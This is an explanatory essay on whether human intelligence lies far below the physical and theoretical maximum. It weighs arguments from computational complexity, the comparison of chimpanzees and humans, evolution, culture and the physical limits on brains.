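# Is human intelligence far below the maximum? The case for room above it and the limits set by computational complexity

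## What do the two claims say, and when do they conflict?

Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of environment. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a mathematical score for it based on an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Humans are far more intelligent than other animals by any measure of this sort, but nobody knows how far they fall below the maximum.

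The question took its modern form in 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so Good expected this machine to design better ones, in a process he called an "intelligence explosion". His prediction holds only if intelligence can rise well above the human level. Some writers think it can, and that human thinking, planning and learning are no nearer the maximum than a chimpanzee's. Others reply that many problems are too hard for any computer and that any mind's knowledge of the world is incomplete, so extra intelligence soon stops helping.

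The *ceiling* for a task is the best performance that any physically possible mind could reach on it with stated resources. *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and that ceiling. In noughts and crosses the headroom is zero, because a careful adult already plays perfectly. In Go, programs now beat every human professional, so there is some headroom, but nobody knows how much.

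### Weak and strong forms

Each claim comes in a modest version and an ambitious one, and writers on both sides slide between them.

- *Weak headroom*: some possible mind could outperform the best humans.
- *Strong headroom*: the gap between humans and the ceiling is at least as large as the gap between chimpanzees and humans.
- *Weak limit*: no mind is omnipotent, and some tasks defeat every possible mind.
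- *Strong limit*: the ceiling lies close to human level.

Few people dispute either of the two weak forms, and many hold both. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), yet in the same paper he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, says AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. It also calls a future superintelligence "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and says it would be constrained by the laws of physics, the real time that experiments take, the resources needed to rearrange matter, ignorance of the world's exact state, computational complexity, and the limits of logic. The blogger Reginald Raye lists similar limits in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* and still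 grants "a great deal of room above us".

The best-known defender of strong headroom is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he asked why anyone should think humans are at the upper bound of skill at science any more than chimpanzees were. He accepts the weak limit, agreeing that even the smartest mind cannot travel faster than light and must stop growing when it runs out of atoms and usable energy. But he argues that a finite limit can still be very high, just as a supernova isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough that a fireproof suit wouldn't protect someone next to it.

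The strong limit has fewer committed defenders. Kevin Kelly, the technology writer, came close to defending it in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He noted that every known physical quantity is finite, inferred that intelligence is too, and asked, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He added that the limits may be only a short distance away. This challenges the other side to produce evidence but doesn't prove that the ceiling is near. *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, published in the magazine Philosophy Now, goes further, arguing from evolutionary history that natural intelligence "caps out at two hard ceilings". François Chollet, the AI researcher to whom Yudkowsky was replying, has compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where polishing hardly matters once the ball is nearly spherical. Alex Towell, who quotes the comparison in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*,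 thinks it mostly wrong. It supports the strong limit only if human intelligence is already close to the maximum.

On a rough scale with chimpanzees at 0 and humans at 1, strong headroom means the ceiling is at 2 or higher, and the strong limit means it is at, say, 1.1 or lower. These two claims cannot both be true, but every other pairing can. A ceiling at 50 is still a ceiling, so it fits both strong headroom and the weak limit. A ceiling at 1.05 fits both the strong limit and weak headroom, because it leaves room for a mind slightly better than any human. Both strong claims would be false if the ceiling were at 1.5, so refuting one does not establish the other.

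The number line assumes that intelligence has a single scale. Kelly rejects this assumption, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Walsh makes the milder point that exponential progress on one scale is only steady progress on a logarithmic one. Whether the maximum is "near" or "far" also depends on the scale. We can avoid this problem by comparing performance on a stated task, which can be measured. A person can therefore accept the strong limit for forecasting the weather on a given day next year and strong headroom for designing proteins without contradiction.

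Walsh does not say where the limit is. He sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to the limit, and little reason to suppose that the limit is far beyond it. Getting from the weak limit to the strong one requires an argument about where the limit is.

### How the cost of a problem grows

The most technical argument of that kind draws on computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. For example, a delivery driver might want the shortest route that leaves the depot, visits every stop once and returns. With 3 stops there are 6 possible orders, with 5 there are 120, with 10 about 3.6 million, and with 20 about 2.4 billion billion. Each new stop multiplies the count by the new number of stops, so *n* stops have *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 possible orders, written *n*!.

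Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and runs for one day. The table lists the largest problem it can finish under four growth rates, and the largest that a machine a million times faster could finish in the same day.

| Steps for a problem of size *n* | Largest *n*, ordinary machine | Largest *n*, machine a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | about 9.3 million | about 9.3 billion |
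| *n*³ | about 44,000 | about 4.4 million |
| 2ⁿ | 46 | 66 |
| *n*! (one step per order of stops) | 16 | 21 |

In the first two rows, the number of steps is a fixed power of *n*, which computer scientists call polynomial growth, and the faster machine handles problems a hundred or a thousand times larger. In the last two rows, a millionfold gain in speed allows twenty extra units of size, or five extra stops. Some exact methods for the route problem are faster than listing every order, but the best guaranteed limit anyone has found on the number of steps still grows exponentially, as in the third row.

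*P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The question "Is there a route shorter than 200 kilometres?" belongs to NP because a computer can check a proposed route by adding up its legs. Finding such a route may be much harder. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same. Nearly all specialists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

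A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, because each NP problem can be rewritten as a case of it. No polynomial-time method can therefore solve every case of an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP. Computer scientists call an NP-hard problem NP-complete if it is also in NP. The Cook–Levin theorem shows, surprisingly, that such problems exist. The University of Illinois' course text *Intractable problems* illustrates the theorem with a very general case: given a fast program, find an input on which it outputs 0. The program can be any answer-checker that outputs 0 for a correct answer, so finding such an input can mean finding a solution to any problem in NP.

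Everyday versions are easy to find. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay on a venture firm's site by someone who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, lists the shortest round trip, the choice of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and the most valuable load for a bag with a weight limit. (Strictly, the yes-or-no versions are NP-complete and the search for the very best answer is NP-hard.)

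*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, because a computer can try candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory for each. For many two-player games, deciding whether a move wins is a PSPACE problem when the board can be any size. To know that a move wins, a player needs a good answer to every reply, and then to every reply after that, and nobody knows a general way to compress this tree of answers into a proof that a computer could check quickly.

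Whether a problem is hard also depends on which cases one considers. If all the driver's stops lie along one straight road, the shortest route is to drive to one end, then the other, and home, even with a thousand stops. The *worst case* is the time needed for the hardest input of a given size. The *average case* is the time needed for a typical input drawn from a stated distribution, such as stops scattered at random over a city. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem. The essay *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* stresses that this leaves open how common the hard cases are. In practice, drivers use a *heuristic*, a method that often finds good answers but isn't guaranteed to find the best one, such as always going next to the nearest unvisited stop.

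### The complexity argument, step by step

Several writers have drawn conclusions about intelligence from facts like these. The technologist Ramez Naam observed that chemists now get trillions of times more computing per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to model, because the computation required grows so steeply with a molecule's size. He applied the same reasoning to the design of minds. If a mind of level *N* takes *N*² units of effort to design, and a machine at level 2 can put in twice the effort of a team at level 1, the machine can design a mind of level √2, or about 1.4. That mind is only 70% as intelligent as the machine. Nathan Myhrvold, once Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued more loosely that some mathematical problems will always challenge computers and that people who work on them need not fear for their jobs.

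The essayist Gwern Branwen collected these arguments in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, filled in the missing premises and set them out as a chain, which in slightly shortened form runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard (NP-hard or similar). Route planning, theorem proving, playing Go and planning with incomplete information are examples.
2. Hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes.
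3. If so, the best agent will solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger case earns only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

Hence an AI that became the best agent in the world would change little in the long run, and if each AI changes little, all of them together will also change little. If a delivery firm's rival bought a route planner a million times faster than its old one, it could guarantee the best route for 21 stops instead of 16. By this reasoning, the rival's vans would save a little fuel, and years later its market share would be about the same.

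Branwen wrote the argument down to attack it. He accepts that the conclusion follows from the five premises but considers each of them questionable or false. He concedes only that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent", which is the weak limit. Some who sound like defenders of the complexity argument also claim only the weak limit. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* opens by warning that even superhuman minds will struggle with such problems, but in the comments its author mostly sides with Branwen and describes complexity as "a soft limit in some circumstances". Pebblebed's essayist is more combative and describes hard problems as boxes that no intelligence can escape. But the essay never establishes how much room the box leaves above human intelligence, which the strong limit depends on.

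### Three ceilings

Branwen's chain starts with the running time of algorithms and ends with the course of history. It involves three different limits, and a mind could be close to one of them while far below another.

The *ceiling on computation* is the limit on how many steps a physically possible mind can perform, how much it can remember, and which problems it can solve exactly with those steps and that memory. The first two premises are about this ceiling, as are the physical limits on how fast computing can be and how little energy it can use.

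The *ceiling on task performance* is the best possible score on a stated task. Premise 3 concerns this ceiling, at least if performance is properly measured by the size of the cases that can be solved. More computation need not raise the score, and in noughts and crosses it adds nothing. A planner that cannot find the shortest route through a thousand stops may still come within one percent of it, which leaves almost no room for improvement that would matter to the driver. On some tasks, missing information limits the score however fast the mind is. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, a survey of views on the subject, cites Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) for the argument that the complexity of the environment limits prediction, and therefore intelligence. That argument would hold even if P equalled NP.

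The *ceiling on results in the world* is the limit on what a mind can bring about, and premises 4 and 5 are about that limit. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk of Pfizer scores intelligence (*I*), relevant knowledge (*K*) and control over the world (*C*) between 0 and 1, and writes an agent's competence as *IKC* + *KC* + *C*. The formula is schematic and nobody has measured its terms, but taken at face value it implies that intelligence can add at most *K* × *C*. An agent with knowledge of 0.2 and control of 0.5 would gain at most 0.1 from maximum intelligence, and an agent that can neither act nor communicate would gain nothing.

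Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree most about this third ceiling. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of thinking holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how the body ages by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary experiments haven't been done yet. Yudkowsky expects that an agent able to design proteins to specification could build its own molecular machinery, and asks why it would then depend on the rest of the human economy. Luuk's analysis suggests that who is right in a given case depends on whether the knowledge the agent needs already exists and, if not, whether the agent can get it from fast digital trials or must wait for slow physical ones.

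## What does the comparison with chimpanzees show?

The usual argument for strong headroom starts from chimpanzees, which with bonobos are our closest living relatives. Imagine a chimpanzee that could wonder whether any mind plans or learns better than its own kind. It has never met a human, and it can outwit many of the animals around it, so it decides that chimpanzees are at the maximum. It is wrong, and people who assume that humans are at the maximum may be making the same mistake. As a chain of premises, the argument runs:

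1. A chimpanzee that took its own planning and learning for the maximum would be wrong.
2. Humans have no better evidence about their own position than that chimpanzee had.
3. A modest change in brains separates humans from chimpanzees, and it had enormous effects.
4. There is no sign that such changes stop being possible, or stop mattering, at the human level.

The first two premises support only the conclusion that being the cleverest known species is no evidence of being at the ceiling. They don't show that the ceiling is far away, because a species at the ceiling wouldn't know of a cleverer one either. The case for strong headroom also needs the other two premises, and most of the dispute is about those.

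The claim that humans have no better evidence is also open to challenge. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Magnus Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can work out a good deal about minds more capable than their own. Ramez Naam similarly argues that physics lets people calculate how much computing a machine the size of the solar system could do. Humans therefore have evidence that the chimpanzee lacked. But such a machine would compute far more than a brain does, so this particular evidence hardly suggests that humans are at the top.

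### The evidence from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) looked to the history of our ancestors for evidence about the last two premises. He asked whether intelligence became harder to improve as it rose. If each gain had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, humans might be close to a practical limit even though no law of nature prevented higher intelligence.

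He estimates that human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains (other researchers say three), and their overall anatomy is much the same. He doubts that size explains much of the difference in ability. Organs can change size quickly under selection, so if a bigger ape brain had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken far less than five million years. He concludes that most of the difference lies in how the brain works, which he calls its algorithms.

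The growth of our ancestors' brains still implies that, for much of that period, extra thinking was worth the increasing energy it required. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allows it to do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy, but our ancestors' brains grew instead.

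About 3.2 million years separate the early ape-like *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. Judging by tools, campfires and the shape of throats, Yudkowsky thinks progress was steady or speeding up over the two periods, though he admits that this is a rough impression. He adds that if gains in intelligence had become steadily harder to make, slower species should have nearly caught up with the leader. That has happened with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of the rest.

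One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger, so that the later gains required more selection than the earlier ones. Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation gives its bearers a fraction *s* more surviving offspring than average, it has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3% and half a million individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is 875 generations. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage has a tenth of the chance and takes ten times as long. Tiny improvements therefore rarely accumulate, and the mutations that made humans cleverer must have brought appreciable benefits. But the formula measures the benefit in offspring, not in intelligence. Yudkowsky grants that if everyone wanted to mate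 with whoever seemed even slightly cleverest, small gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring.

The comparison is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligence is extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, we would still find that it had evolved here, because nobody exists to observe the planets where it didn't. Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom and gives the example of burglars who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes longer than five hours on average. The few who open all five will find that each lock took roughly the same time, however much the locks differ in difficulty. By this reasoning, a very improbable step on the way to humans should take up a large share of Earth's history. The step from apes to humans took only the last few million years, so it was probably about as easy as it looks.

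All this evidence concerns how intelligence rose to the human level. Yudkowsky assumes that further gains don't become sharply harder just above that level, because there is no known reason why they would. That is a sensible default, but some of the evidence he cites counts against it. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and selection does not seem to have pushed strongly for larger brains in recent times. He infers that either increases in brain size had begun to improve thinking less, or improvements in thinking had begun to add fewer offspring. Only the first would suggest a nearby ceiling on intelligence, and the fossils don't show which explanation is right.

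### The least intelligent species that could build a civilization

If humans are far below the maximum, why aren't we more intelligent? In *Science AMA series*, an online question session, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first.

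The Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* gives the reasoning in more detail. Evolution took about 50 million years to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of chimpanzees, and about 5 million more to produce human brains. Farming began only 12,000 years ago, and everything from cities to computers followed. If a less intelligent ancestor could have started this process, it would have done so, and its descendants would now be asking how intelligent they are. A species in a young civilization should therefore expect to have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to build one. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum were also the maximum physics allows.

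The genetic formula supports one step of this. At 25 years a generation, 12,000 years is 480 generations, little more than half of what a new mutation with a 3% advantage needs to spread. Evolution has had little time to redesign the brain since farming began. (Some researchers have claimed that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold over this period, but much of it may concern matters such as digesting milk and wheat.)

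The argument explains our present level of intelligence without supposing that we hit a ceiling. But it cannot show how high the ceiling is, because the minimum intelligence needed for civilization could be just below the maximum possible, though that would be an odd coincidence. The argument also assumes that brains were still improving when civilization began, or had only just become good enough, which the archaeological record makes doubtful.

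### Are all general minds equal in the end?

David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, rejects the comparison. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that human brains are *Turing-complete*, meaning they can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Their hardware can therefore differ from that of other minds only in speed and memory. In his view, people can add both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

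The remaining possibility is that humans cannot grasp some ideas at any speed. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if an idea required a special piece of brain, that piece would be a kind of computer, and we could build an artificial version and attach it. He cites Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I" in a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a fictional "General Intelligence Theorem" similarly holds that any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable.

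But two machines that can run the same programs may need very different amounts of time and memory. *Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps work out human civilization, but no such ant will ever exist, and most of the understanding would be in the notebooks, not the ant. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a person who cannot learn linear algebra. If this person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand linear algebra. An immortal mouse could run the same simulation. If universality in this sense covers mice, it cannot be what separates humans from chimpanzees, and minds that share it can differ as much as a mouse and von Neumann.

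Deutsch accepts much of this. He told Patel that some route-planning problems would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also thinks that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind, even with its smaller memory. In his view, apes lack a program for creating explanations, which a mind either has or lacks.

Patel pressed Deutsch on whether all humans have it. More than a fifth of American adults in one national survey scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people struggle to total a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could all learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said most could if they acquired the right knowledge and culture, and compared them with an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to study. Patel answered that identical twins who grow up in different families have similar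 IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins alike in ways nobody has measured.

Whether there is headroom doesn't depend on who is right about the twins. Time is one of the resources that set a ceiling, and most goals have deadlines. A doctor who would need 300 years to reach the right diagnosis cannot treat the patient. Deutsch's plan to speed up human thinking also assumes that thinkers faster than present humans are possible, so he accepts some headroom. Universality may still rule out a mind whose ideas humans could never follow, even with unlimited time, memory and technical help. That would be important for what humans can understand, but there could still be strong headroom for nearly every practical task.

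### Brains or culture?

A different objection accepts that humans do far more than chimpanzees but gives most of the credit to culture. No one has invented a spacecraft alone, for example. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the case at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A contributor to the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises his examples, which include European explorers who died in places where local people knew how to live, and isolated societies that forgot how to make boats when their populations fell too low. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals but lacked the knowledge that the locals had learned from earlier generations.

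Tests of young children and apes offer some support. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying to do. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social tasks if humans have a special ability to learn from others.

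On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and orangutans 59%. Chimpanzees were better than children at adding quantities and using the stick, but worse at judging causes before they acted. On the social tasks, children succeeded about 74% of the time, and both kinds of ape between 33% and 36%.

These results don't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were still very early in their development. A human ran all the tests, which may have helped the children on the social tasks. The tasks may also be too coarse to pick up important differences between apes and children, since monkeys and even ravens scored much like apes on them. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer,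 2012) reports this result for 18 macaques and baboons, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports it for ravens. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* reviews other experiments that show signs of a difference, in which children were quicker than chimpanzees to drop a familiar solution for a more efficient one.

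Even so, Herrmann and colleagues found a large gap in the very skills that let children learn from others. Better brains may not explain all of this gap. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a hypothesis that part of it comes from human babies' slow physical development. A young chimpanzee can soon explore alone, but a human baby can't move around by itself, so it watches its caregivers and learns from them.

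Magnus Vinding concludes that the step from chimpanzees to humans cannot happen twice. Our ancestors went from no symbolic language to language, and from no accumulating technology to technology that improves with each generation. He calls these "zero-to-one" differences. Later minds can have better theories and machines, but they cannot repeat the change from having no science to having some. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that the known facts would fit a species with language and only, say, one and a half times the intelligence of other primates. If so, the post predicts that machines would become "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

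Yudkowsky grants part of this objection, agreeing that if accumulated knowledge gets the credit for the moon landing, individual brains must get less. But he doubts that culture and brains can be separated neatly, since chimpanzees that could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. *How Smart Are Humans?* offers the opposite hunch, that orangutans with language might in time outcompete humans without it. Nobody can run either experiment. The closest natural case is Genie, a girl who spent her first 13 years in isolation. At 14 she had a mental age of between five and eight, but she had also suffered severe abuse, so we can learn little from her case about the effect of language alone.

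Evolution may also have improved social learning and individual reasoning together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran and Bornean orangutans in zoos. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones. The Sumatran zoo animals were better at solving problems, although both groups lived in similar conditions. We would expect this if a species that benefits from learning socially also evolves to think better alone.

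Even if culture explains most of human success, humans may not be near the limit of what culture can do. We pass on knowledge through speech and writing, and a student may need twenty years to learn what an expert knows. A digital mind could copy the expert in minutes. Yudkowsky suggests that we may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". He also gives the best objection, a model in which a civilization's power depends on its population multiplied by the share of knowledge that its members pass on. In this model, a thousand individuals who share 1% have more power than a hundred million who share nothing, but even if the thousand shared everything, they would have less power than a hundred million who share 1%. The first step above zero can therefore matter more than all the improvement after it. The printing press is some evidence against this model, because it only improved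 on writing and yet preceded a larger rise in human power than writing had brought.

Vinding is right that language cannot be invented again, but the same is true of every invention, and new ones have kept coming. The culture objection weakens the claim that a modest change in brains had enormous effects, because the change had those effects only when combined with thousands of years of shared learning. It leaves open whether further steps of similar size are possible.

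### Was human intelligence the last step?

The essay in Philosophy Now that puts humans at the top of the universe relies on the work of the biologist John Maynard Smith. He identified eight major transitions in the history of life, each a change in how information passes between generations. They include the move to DNA, the origin of sexual reproduction, the rise of large colonies such as those of ants and, last, human intelligence through language.

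The fact that humans are the most intelligent species so far doesn't show that no species could be smarter. In his essay, James Miles gives a separate argument that evolution can go no further. He says that cleverer primates are better at cheating, so their groups usually stay small. Language and shared ideas let humans live in groups of thousands or millions held together by culture. From then on, he argues, natural selection had nothing to act on and could not make us any smarter. He thinks the same would happen to any other species that reached this point, so intelligent aliens would have an average IQ of about 100.

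Selection on humans probably didn't stop altogether, since genetic changes followed the invention of farming. But if selection for intelligence did stop once culture took over, our intelligence would have stayed at the level just enough to start culture, which is Bostrom's picture of a species near the minimum. Miles gives a reason for evolution to stop, but it could have stopped well short of what is possible. He also limits his conclusion to what the universe can produce "naturally", so it doesn't cover minds that people design.

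### The long wait before farming

The archaeological record is evidence against the view that greater intelligence quickly brings power. *Homo sapiens* appeared around 200,000 years ago, or earlier by some estimates, but farming began only 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. In a passage in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman says that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He attributes humans' later gain in power to culture, not to greater innate intelligence.

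The post itself raises a related worry, that human dominance over chimpanzees is only a single case. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards still sometimes kill them. If greater intelligence generally brought control over other species, we should see smarter species controlling less intelligent ones throughout the animal kingdom. Instead there seems to be one sharp break, between humans and all other animals.

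Chapman probably exaggerates. Early humans already cooked and ground their food, using methods that each generation had to teach the next, and hunter-gatherer technology can be very sophisticated. Knowledge that builds on itself also grows slowly at first, so we would expect a long period of little progress even if the decisive change in brains came at the start.

The delay is a stronger objection to the idea that humans are near the minimum intelligence for civilization. At 25 years a generation, about 7,500 generations passed before farming began, more than eight times as many as a mutation with a 3% advantage needs to spread. If greater intelligence was useful throughout, evolution had time to raise it well above the level of the first *Homo sapiens*, and the first farmers may have been considerably cleverer than farming required. Small populations or a lack of accumulated knowledge may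 have delayed farming. Intelligence may instead have stayed flat because the benefits of bigger or better brains no longer outweighed the drawbacks, but then we need to know why that changed. "The least intelligent species that could build a civilization" is therefore a rough description of humans, and we don't know how far off it could be.

### How much room is above us?

None of these objections gives a reason to think that the best humans are exactly at the maximum, and Deutsch's own proposal for faster thinking implies that they aren't. Weak headroom is therefore easy to defend, but strong headroom is much harder to support because nobody has a good measure of the gap above us or the gap below us.

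Magnus Vinding uses chess to try to measure how far the best humans are from beginners and from perfect play. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. On those figures, the best human is more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below the ceiling. A 700-point gap is still large enough that Carlsen could expect to score less than 2% against a perfect player. Chess is a narrow game, and there is no comparable scale for science or politics.

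*Limits to Learning* observes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes reached similar levels of intelligence on very different branches of the tree of life. It suggests that the data available to a mind limits its intelligence more than its brain does, and that humans got further by pooling what they learned. The pattern gives this view some support, but there could be another explanation. Animals with larger brains need more food and more time to grow up, so these species could have stopped at similar levels because the benefits of a larger brain no longer outweighed those demands.

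Yudkowsky relies instead on abilities that humans lack. We can't extend our minds onto new hardware, rewrite our own mental programs or follow a billion steps of reasoning without error. He doubts that such a young species has already passed every important threshold. *How Smart Are Humans?* agrees that machines will have more speed, memory and data, but examines how good the brain's methods are for the resources they use. They might be close to *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other method could do better at one kind of thinking without doing worse at another. In that case, a mind with more hardware could still greatly outperform us, but cleverer design would add little. If the brain's methods are poor, better design could add a lot even on the same hardware. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show how good the brain's methods are, because it shows only that one brain works better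 than another.

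## How much room do biology, physics and theory leave above the human brain?

Biologists and physicists can measure a brain against absolute standards, such as the least energy a signal needs, as well as against other animals' brains. Some parts of the human brain are close to the limit for living tissue, but other hardware has far higher limits. Theorists have also defined a best possible mind, although nobody could build it.

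### Why bigger brains bring diminishing returns

The brain makes up only about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, roughly 20 watts at rest. In newborns the share is 65%, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a survey of research on the physical constraints on brains. Most of the brain's energy goes to communication within it, which accounts for 80% of energy use in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

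It is hard to gain intelligence by adding neurons because carrying signals between them takes time, energy and space. When a mammal's brain evolves to have more neurons, each neuron has more others to connect with, so it tends to grow. Larger cells lie further apart, so the axons, the long fibres that carry signals between them, have to be longer. Signals then take more time to arrive unless the axons also become thicker. Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed therefore takes about four times the width and four times the energy, and the thicker axon fills sixteen times the space.

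As brains get larger from species to species, neurons grow too little to stay equally well connected, and axons thicken too little to prevent delays. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the brain. A signal takes more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's. A cow's brain is over 100 times larger than a mouse's, but a cow is no cleverer. Large brains compensate by dividing into specialised areas with few long connections between them. Those few connections seem to matter a great deal. In a 2009 brain-imaging study by Martijn van den Heuvel, people with more direct routes between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

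Primates partly escaped the problem, because their neurons are hardly larger in species with larger brains. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles too, whereas in rodents it rises by only 60%. A human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms, but a rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. A biologist who had studied only rodents might have concluded that no land animal could have so many neurons, so we should be careful about treating a limit on one kind of brain as a limit on all brains.

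Smaller neurons would shorten the wiring further, but they would also be noisier. Neurons produce their signals with ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open or close at random. The random openings rarely matter when a neuron has many channels, but a thinner axon has fewer. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres, where one channel opening by accident can set off a signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Stiffer valves would misfire less often, but they would take more energy to open.

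Laughlin doubts that brains face a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, but he expects each further investment to bring less than the one before. Diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, as Yampolskiy points out in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh. The terms of the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … keep shrinking, yet the total grows beyond any number. But growth of this kind can almost stop in practice. The sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20.

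Some evidence also suggests that the basic design of brains leaves little room for improvement. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, notes that the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, but their circuits for vision, smell and navigation all have the same basic arrangement. When separate branches of life evolve the same design, biologists often infer that it is close to the best available. However, these animals all had to use neurons because evolution can only modify existing parts, while an engineer can start again with different ones.

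### What physics allows

Most of the constraints on brains come from neurons, skulls and the supply of food. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and optical fibre is about two million times faster. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run billions of cycles a second. Electronic parts also become unreliable when they are small enough, and signals still take time to cross a large machine, so engineers face some of the same compromises. But machines can use far more energy than brains. One gigawatt would power 50 million brains, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, cites a forecast that sites supplying 1 to 5 gigawatts will probably be available for training AI by 2030.

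Physics also limits how much computing a brain's own 20 watts could support. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin, so the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

Twenty watts is 20 joules a second. Dividing 20 by 3 × 10⁻²¹ gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

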